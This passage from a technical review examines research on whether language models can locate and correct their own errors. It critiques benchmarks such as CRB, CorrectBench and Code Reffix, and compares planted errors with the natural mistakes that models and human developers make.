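Since the question and the error are identical in both conditions, missing knowledge cannot explain the gap. The models could reach the right answer but often did not attempt a correction. In Tsui's simplest example, 1 + 1 = 3, the model ends its reply straight after the wrong answer. The word "Wait" makes it unnatural to stop there.

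A model that ignores the wrong answer and works out 1 + 1 afresh gets full marks, so accuracy on external errors largely tests whether a model can solve the problem with a wrong answer in view. The comparison therefore does not measure localisation. As Tsui acknowledges, an external error also differs from the model's own both in who seems to have written it and in where the model's new turn begins, so the comparison does not show that models treat their own text differently because they recognise it as theirs.

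Every item also contains an error, so withdrawing every answer after "Wait" would not lower a model's score. Huang and colleagues found that asking models to review their work made them abandon right answers. Adding "Wait" after correct answers would show how often it has the same effect.

The training data are a likely cause. In four of the ordinary fine-tuning datasets that Tsui examined, at least half the examples contain no correction words such as "Wait" or "However", while the median example has 30 in one collection of reasoning traces and 170 in another. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces and cut its blind spot by 76.0%. Part of that drop came from worse performance on external errors, which lowers the measured blind spot. On SCLI5, external accuracy fell from 0.797 to 0.678; if it had stayed the same, the new blind spot would be 0.22 instead of 0.09. Most of the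 improvement was still real, because internal accuracy rose from 0.136 to 0.619.

Reasoning models have a small or negative blind spot. Von Recum and colleagues found that these models also recover well when someone alters their chain of thought. They took problems that nine open reasoning models had all solved, altered each model's reasoning partway through and let it continue. Most models still reached the right answer nearly every time, often after expressing doubt with a word such as "wait". One type of alteration was a step written by another model and meant to be incorrect, but the paper's example, that putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives 500 plus that number, is correct. Some recoveries may therefore have followed steps that needed no correction, although the models also coped with false facts and irrelevant text.

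Tsui also tested three small models on mistakes they had made themselves. When given these mistakes as external errors, the models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. The blind spot can't be calculated here because the sample consists of errors that the models had left uncorrected. Tsui treats the figures as a lower bound on the share of their own errors that the models knew enough to catch. Some of these successes may be new attempts that happened to come out right. Asking the same questions again without the wrong answer would show how many.

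### Hints that come from the model itself

Of the three abilities that Li distinguishes, the paper gives scores only for detection and correction. The results cover the errors that three models made on 500 of the harder GSM8K problems:

| Model | Errors | Detected | Corrected without a hint | Corrected with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 17 (57%) | 5 (17%) | 8 (27%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 137 (82%) | 45 (27%) | 26 (15%) |
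| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 15 (10%) | 43 (29%) | 19 (13%) |

The hint says which step contains the error, but the model itself supplied that location and nobody checked it. Li concludes that hints hurt all three models, yet DeepSeek corrected eight errors with a hint and five without. The other two models corrected far fewer errors with a hint. This drop doesn't contradict Tyen and colleagues, who found that correct locations help, since a model given an incorrect location may well do worse than one left to search for the error freely.

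Li's main claim is an "accuracy-correction paradox", in which the most accurate model corrects the smallest share of its errors. The evidence is weak. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek's correction rate (6% to 35%) contains the whole interval for GPT-3.5 (20% to 34%), and three more corrections by DeepSeek would have closed the gap between the two models' rates.

Li's proposed explanation is that stronger models make deeper errors, such as misreading the problem, while weaker ones make slips in calculation. This is reasonable, but the models classified their own errors. DeepSeek's shares of 44%, 33% and 22% also can't come from all 30 of its errors, though they fit four, three and two out of nine.

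The detection scores are hard to compare because they cover only wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would score 100%. GPT-3.5 may be better than Claude 3 Haiku at noticing errors, or it may just be more likely to call any solution wrong. To tell which, we would need to know how often each model rejected correct solutions.

### Diagnosis and repair in code

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces CorrectBench, a broader benchmark that compares 11 correction methods on commonsense questions, mathematics and code. It scores only the final result, so it does not separate finding errors from fixing them. Some gains look large. For example, Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, raised average accuracy on the difficult science questions of GPQA from 18.6% to 40.7%.

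That baseline is suspiciously low, since GPQA questions normally have four options and guessing would give about 25%. Some of the improvement may come from answering in a form that the graders could read, rather than from correcting mistakes. Huang and colleagues found a similar problem in earlier work on Self-Refine. A better initial prompt scored 81.8 on a writing task, and adding self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

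*Code Reffix* (Di, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates diagnosis from repair. Its evaluation set has 293 faulty programs from submissions to two code-writing benchmarks. A model repairs each program in three settings: directly, after writing its own diagnosis, and with a reference diagnosis. The model is always given the task description, the error message and a failed test, so this is correction with outside feedback. The table gives the percentage of programs that passed.

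| Model | No diagnosis | Own diagnosis | Reference diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.5 | 51.5 | 64.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 54.3 | 56.7 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o | 43.7 | 35.5 | 57.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45.7 | 49.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 12.0 | 15.4 | 58.4 |

With the reference diagnosis, the small Qwen model nearly catches up with GPT-5. Di and colleagues infer that poor diagnosis mainly holds back small models, while large ones are limited mainly by repair. But DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the reference diagnosis with access to the correct program, and the diagnosis includes advice on the repair as well as the error's location. In their example, a loop uses the same list element twice, and the advice to start the inner loop from i + 1 instead of 0 already describes the fix. The last column therefore measures how well a model can turn a described fix into code, which is easier than working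 out a fix for a known location. Giving the model only the location or the cause would come closer to measuring repair.

In another of their experiments, one model repaired programs using diagnoses from other models. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B repaired 15.4% of programs with its own diagnoses and 45.7% with GPT-5's. DeepSeek-V3.2 repaired 45.7% with no diagnosis but only 36.5% with Llama3-8B's diagnoses. So bad diagnoses can be worse than none even for a strong model, which fits Li's results for GPT-3.5 and Claude.

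Diagnosing a failure can also be less effective than trying again. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) tests models that write programs to control robots. In one of its evaluations, reflecting on the failure recovered 56.0% of failed attempts, while sampling a new program recovered more and used fewer tokens.

### Steps and tokens

The tests differ in what counts as a location, who decides where the error is, and how much of the original text a repair must keep.

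| Test | Location of the error | Who determines it | What the repair must keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyen and colleagues | First wrong step | Human annotators, or a program for Dyck languages | The steps before the error |
| Tsui | Not scored | Nobody | Nothing, as the model adds its correction afterwards |
| Li | First wrong step, not scored | The model under test | Nothing |
| Di and colleagues | Part of a written diagnosis | DeepSeek-V3.2, with the correct program | Nothing |
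| CRB | Every replaced token | The benchmark's makers, who planted it | Every token above the confidence threshold |

Step-level tests seldom require the rest of the text to stay the same, and for written reasoning they hardly could. Suppose a problem asks for the cost of three boxes at 4 dollars each plus 2 dollars for delivery, and a model writes:

1. The boxes cost 3 + 4 = 7 dollars.
2. With delivery, the total is 7 + 2 = 9 dollars.

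Only the first step contains a mistake, but correcting it to 3 × 4 = 12 makes the second step wrong as well. In a program, the second line would be `total = boxes + 2` and could stay unchanged, because it refers to the earlier result by name instead of copying its value. This makes code much better suited to in-place repair. An autoregressive model can also leave the rest of a program unchanged if the required format lets it write only the edit, as with gpt-4.1-nano.

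The example also shows why step-level tests need rules for deciding which step is to blame. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) uses Claude Opus 5.5 to label the first wrong step, and tells it not to count a step as wrong if it follows correctly from an earlier wrong result. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* similarly asks for the step where the error originated, not where it becomes visible.

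Prompts also differ in how much they reveal. The prompt in *Credit Assignment with Resets* states that the model's answer is wrong, so the model only has to find the error. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) lets the model reply that there is no error, so it also tests whether the model can detect that one exists. A judge that also receives a reference solution, as Claude Opus 5.5 did, has an easier task than the model in either of these setups.

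Scores for finding wrong steps and wrong tokens are not directly comparable. The arithmetic solutions in BIG-Bench Mistake average five steps, so a random guess at the wrong step would be right about one time in five, while a random guess at one wrong token in a 56-token program would be right 1.8% of the time. Finding the wrong step also locates the error less precisely. In the delivery problem, a model that identifies the first step as wrong must still work out whether the mistake is the plus sign or one of the numbers.

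The location of an error can be ambiguous in CRB too, because changing a different token can sometimes fix it. Suppose the correct program sets `a = 3` and returns `a + 2`, and the planted error changes the 2 to a 1. Changing the 3 to a 4 also makes the program return 5. Flagging the 3 would count as a false alarm in the localisation score, although the repaired program would pass its tests.

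## Do planted errors stand in for the errors models make?

Error-supervised fine-tuning trains a model on random wrong tokens, and CRB then tests it on similar ones. The model may therefore have learned to recognise random replacements rather than errors in general. If so, its lead over mask-only fine-tuning should shrink on mistakes that look like ordinary code.

### Errors that the model finds plausible

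Zhang and colleagues tested this by rebuilding CRB with more plausible errors. They masked one token in a correct function body and took the five most probable tokens at that position according to the original Open-dCoder-0.5B. They discarded the correct token and any token of a different type, then put the most probable remaining one into the program. They skipped 333 of the 4,715 positions because no suitable token remained. After removing duplicates and programs that still passed their tests, they had 2,761 programs. These include mistakes a human programmer could easily make, such as `distance >= threshold` in place of `distance < threshold`, or `balance = 1` in place of `balance = 0`.

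They also generated a matching set of 3,213 programs with random errors. The next table shows the geometric mean probability that Open-dCoder assigned to the wrong tokens on HumanEval, given the rest of the body but not the token itself.

| Error type | Median rank, random | Median rank, plausible | Probability, random | Probability, plausible | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 20.5 | 2 | 0.0000097 | 0.0095 | about 975 times |
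| Identifier | 39 | 2 | 0.0000070 | 0.0035 | about 494 times |
| Literal | 3 | 2 | 0.00054 | 0.0071 | about 13 times |

Open-dCoder gave even the plausible wrong operators a probability of only about 1%, because it usually ranked the correct token first. When a model writes code by always choosing its most probable token, its mistakes are tokens that it ranked first at the time. The plausible errors are therefore closer to a model's own mistakes than random errors are, but Open-dCoder would not have made most of them with the rest of the body in view.

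Both fine-tuned versions of Open-dCoder did worse on plausible errors than on random ones. The last column is the error-supervised model's lead over the mask-only model on plausible errors, divided by its lead on random errors.

| Score | Mask-only, random | Error-supervised, random | Mask-only, plausible | Error-supervised, plausible | Share of lead kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit@1 | 0.147 | 0.222 | 0.092 | 0.129 | 48.5% |
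| Hit@6 | 0.570 | 0.662 | 0.434 | 0.512 | 85.3% |
| Pass@1, T = 1 | 0.140 | 0.185 | 0.087 | 0.116 | 66.2% |
| Pass@1, T = 4 | 0.243 | 0.288 | 0.187 | 0.219 | 72.5% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the error-supervised model learned to do more than recognise its own training noise, but that about half of its lead over the mask-only model in ranking the error first depends on the wrong token being implausible. Its relative advantage held up better. After four rounds, it repaired 19% more programs than the mask-only model when the errors were random and 17% more when they were plausible.

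The comparison with the original model is less favourable. Without fine-tuning, Open-dCoder repaired 25.9% of the random errors and 21.2% of the plausible ones after four rounds. The error-supervised model led it by 2.9 points on random errors but only 0.7 on plausible ones. The 72.5% in the table looks better partly because mask-only fine-tuning made the model worse at repairing plausible errors.

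The error-supervised model's Hit@1 lead shrank most on operator errors, where it kept 30% of that lead, compared with 63% on identifier errors. Changing `<` to `>` often produces normal-looking code, and only the function's description shows that it is wrong. The original model also had difficulty with these errors, and its confidence gap on operators fell from 0.086 to 0.034. After four rounds, it still repaired slightly more of them than the error-supervised model did (19.4% against 18.7%).

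Operators also had the largest increase in probability, which would fit a model that had only learned to spot improbable tokens. But identifiers moved furthest in rank, from 39 to 2, and kept the most of the lead. Zhang and colleagues draw no conclusion from the split by error type, which seems right because the two measures of plausibility give opposite results.

Literals are a weak test because the random errors were already plausible. CRB takes the wrong number from elsewhere in the same function, and functions contain few numbers, most of them small. As a result, 81% of the random literal errors were among Open-dCoder's top five predictions. The error-supervised model also led by only 1.3 points on these errors after one round, so the share of that lead it kept means little.

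This experiment covers only the 0.5B models, with one error per program and one training run for each version. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat it with LLaDA-8B, where error supervision had its largest effect on localisation. They also wrote, but did not run, a harsher version that picks the wrong token that gets the highest confidence once it is visible in the program. The refinement loop compares this same confidence with its threshold.

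### Programs the models got wrong themselves

Zhang and colleagues also tested repair on errors that models had made themselves. The original Open-dCoder wrote a function body for every task in the four datasets, and 940 of these programs failed their tests. The error-supervised version produced another 865 failing programs. The original, mask-only and error-supervised models then tried to repair both sets with the usual loop.

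No model fixed more than three programs in either set, with pass rates between 0.000 and 0.003. On the original model's failures, 16 rounds worked no better than four. A software fault probably doesn't explain these results, because the same procedure repaired 31% of a set of CRB operator errors after four rounds.

The failed programs were too far from correct ones. Zhang and colleagues counted the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn each program into the reference solution. A CRB program with one error needs one edit. The original model's failures needed a median of 59, in bodies averaging 74 tokens. On HumanEval the median was 109, in bodies averaging 113 tokens. These counts may overstate the repair needed, because some programs may be closer to a different correct solution, but only four of the 940 were within four edits of the reference.

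Zhang and colleagues say the trial does not show whether models are aware of their errors. A model would score zero whether or not it recognised that its program was wrong, because it could not make the program work by replacing a few tokens. Localisation scores could not distinguish the two cases either, because nobody knows which tokens in these programs are wrong.

In the first round, the models remasked any tokens in only 22% to 31% of the original model's failed programs. In the rest, every token in the body had a confidence above 0.9, so using low token confidence to detect errors would have missed most of these failures. This is not very surprising, since the model had filled each position with a token to which it assigned a high probability.

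The trial mainly shows how narrow CRB's scope is. CRB tests whether a model can fix a few wrong tokens in an otherwise correct program, and small models seldom fail that way. Only 12 of the 940 failures were within eight tokens of the reference. At that rate, collecting 200 such near misses would take about 16,000 failed programs. A stronger model would probably produce near misses more often.

### When training on inserted errors did not carry over

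In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) directly compared inserted errors with natural ones in autoregressive models. They fine-tuned three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-Math, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2) on multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4×4 Sudoku puzzles, where each move had to fill a cell that had only one possible digit.

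A fifth of the worked solutions used for training contained one to four inserted errors. Each error was followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. For example, a solution might contain the wrong sum 9872 + 86380 = 106252, followed by those words and the correct sum, 96252. The loss excluded the wrong step, so the models were trained to correct errors but not to make them.

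Wu and colleagues tested the models on solutions that stopped just after the first error. They checked whether the models flagged the mistake in the next step and corrected it in the step after that. Some errors came from the generator used in training. Others were natural errors, made by a copy of the same model fine-tuned only on correct solutions.

| Model and task | Measure | Inserted errors | Natural errors |
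|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | Recognised | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | Recognised | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Recognised | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Corrected | 99% | 40% |

The training also did little to improve the final answers. Accuracy on multiplication rose by less than five points for every model. On Sudoku it rose by about ten points for Qwen and Llama and not at all for Gemma.

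On multiplication, the result can't be explained by the inserted errors being of the wrong kind. Wu and colleagues collected 100 faulty solutions from each model and drew 10,000 inserted errors for each wrong step. For 95% to 99% of the natural errors, the generator reproduced the exact wrong step at least once. Wu and colleagues therefore attribute the result to the way errors depend on context, since a model makes particular mistakes in particular sums while the generator inserts mistakes at random.

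This makes sense if a model checks a step by working it out again. An inserted error usually falls on a step the model can do, so it gets a different result from the one in the text. With a natural error, it may well get the same wrong number. Qwen repeated the wrong step in a quarter of the cases where it failed to correct a natural multiplication error. However, natural errors also tend to occur at difficult steps, where any error would be harder to correct. Inserting a different wrong number at those steps would show how much of the drop comes from difficulty alone.

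These results do not contradict those from CRB. CRB contains only inserted errors, and Wu and colleagues' models also did well on inserted errors, at least in the cases above. They failed on natural errors, and the CRB models' only trial at repairing those was the uninformative one. The required behaviour also differs, because an autoregressive model has to write that it made a mistake and then redo the step, while the diffusion loop only has to give the wrong token a low probability and predict well once that token is masked.

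Error-supervised training helped LLaDA2.0-mini revise its own answers on ParallelBench. On each new pass, the model can see what it wrote in parallel on the last one, so it has information that it lacked before. A model that gets a carry wrong has no new information when it rechecks the sum. Natural errors may therefore be fairly easy to correct when they come from parallel writing and hard when they come from a gap in the model's ability. Tsui's small models may be an example of the hard case, since they seldom got the right answer when shown mistakes they had earlier left uncorrected.

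### Older evidence from bug detectors

Researchers who trained neural networks to find bugs had faced the same problem several years earlier. In *DeepMutants*, Richter and Wehrheim (2021) trained two detectors to tell wrong operators from correct ones in Java. They planted errors for the first by replacing operators with any other operator, and for the second by following stricter rules from mutation testing, in which engineers plant bugs to check whether a test suite catches them. For instance, they replaced a comparison with another comparison under these rules. The table gives the percentage of cases that each detector judged correctly.

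| Errors used in training | Tested on any-operator errors | Tested on similar-operator errors | Tested on real bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any operator | 89.0 | 66.5 | 53.9 |
| Similar operator | 70.2 | 73.4 | 59.7 |

Each detector did better than the other on the kind of error it was trained on. The detector that scored 89% on planted bugs was barely better than chance on real ones.

Richter and Wehrheim then used a masked language model to choose the wrong tokens, much as Zhang and colleagues later did for plausible CRB, but they used the results for training. Their detector located 48% of real operator bugs, up from 36% with the same architecture. Error-supervised fine-tuning could choose its wrong tokens the same way. ProSeCo, the correction method from Schiff and colleagues, already goes further by training on the model's own drafts.

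He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, found that a detector can also fail when bugs are mixed with a realistic amount of correct code. Replacing planted bugs with real ones cut one detector's recall by 56% but its precision by only 7%. Adding the correct code lowered its precision to 3%.

The main test of variable misuse has 336 faulty functions and 61,539 correct ones. A detector trained only on planted bugs caught 35.4% of the faulty functions, but only 3.4% of its alarms were right. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 5% of the correct functions, which is still far more functions than the 336 faulty ones. With equal numbers of faulty and correct functions, about 87% of its alarms would have been right. CRB contains no correct programs, so it would not reveal this weakness even if its errors were perfectly realistic.

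He and colleagues addressed this with a second round of training on real bugs and plenty of correct code, which raised precision from 3% to 65% but lowered recall from 35% to 14%. Richter and Wehrheim's *Can we learn from developer mistakes?* (2022) reported that a similar second stage, with 33,000 real bug fixes, nearly doubled the number of real bugs a model located. Its ability to repair them stayed the same or improved. In that work, training on planted errors fell short mainly in teaching the model to locate real bugs.

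Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) compared planted and accidental bugs from a coding agent in *BugPilot*. They had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 add features to existing software, and collected the cases in which it accidentally broke a test. They also told the agent to plant bugs on purpose. GPT-5 fixed 68% of the planted bugs and 53% of the accidental ones. The paper describes the accidental bugs as the hardest for all three models tested, but GPT-4o fixed more of those (18.5%) than of the planted ones (13.4%). The accidental bugs came with far larger changes, averaging 4,376 tokens against 435, so size may explain much of the difficulty.

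*SWE-at-Scale* (2026) takes patterns from real bug fixes and plants similar bugs in other code, which keeps the convenience of planting while using the kinds of mistakes real developers make. The resulting tasks were more varied and realistic than those from earlier synthetic methods, and harder for current coding agents.

### Errors that change the length

The refinement loop cannot add or remove tokens, so CRB leaves out many small bugs that occur in real code. In one example from Richter and Wehrheim's 2022 paper, a condition reads `if namespace:` where the developer meant `if not namespace:`. The fix is to insert one word, which the loop cannot do. The same limit affects the trial on failed programs, since even a program two or three edits from the reference may need an insertion.

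Zhang and colleagues point to other diffusion models that can change a text's length, including Edit Flows and DiffusER, which build text through edits such as insertions and deletions. A benchmark for such models could remove tokens and add extra ones, as well as swap in wrong ones, and could eventually remove whole lines.

The localisation scores would have to change to handle missing and surplus tokens. When a word is missing, every token present may be correct, so the model would need a score for each gap between tokens, such as the probability that it would insert something there. A body of L tokens has L + 1 such gaps, counting both ends. With a surplus token, more than one location can be right. If the faulty text contains `((n)` and the correct text `(n)`, deleting either opening bracket gives the same result, so the scorer should accept either location.

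A model that can insert and delete freely could also replace the whole function, so the benchmark would need to count unnecessary changes, as *Precise Debugging Benchmark* does with edit precision.

### Known positions or realistic errors

Making a benchmark more realistic can make it harder to tell where the errors are, as the accidental bugs in *BugPilot* show. The software worked before the agent started adding a feature, but most of the agent's changes presumably belong to that feature, so comparing the two versions does not reveal which tokens are wrong. A tester can still measure whether a model makes the tests pass, but not whether it found the error.

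Real single-token bug fixes are a compromise. Richter and Wehrheim (2022) used PyPIBugs, a collection of more than 2,000 real bugs from Python projects. In one of them, a loop calls `patches.remove(applied)` where it should remove `patch`. The developer's fix shows which token was wrong, and many of these bugs would fit CRB's format. But the fixes are public, so a model may have seen the corrected code during training. Code from a large project is also harder to run in isolation than a short exercise. Finally, people made these mistakes, and a language model's mistakes may be different.

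How realistic a benchmark's errors need to be depends on how its scores will be used. Planted errors are a poor guide to how often a model will catch its own mistakes. On Sudoku, Qwen caught 94% of inserted errors but only 8% of its own. Planted errors are more useful for comparing models, provided that they are plausible. In the *DeepMutants* experiment, the detector that did better on real bugs also did better on the more carefully planted errors, but worse on the cruder ones. The experiment compared only two detectors, but it suggests that developers choosing between correction methods should give more weight to the plausible version of CRB than to the random one.
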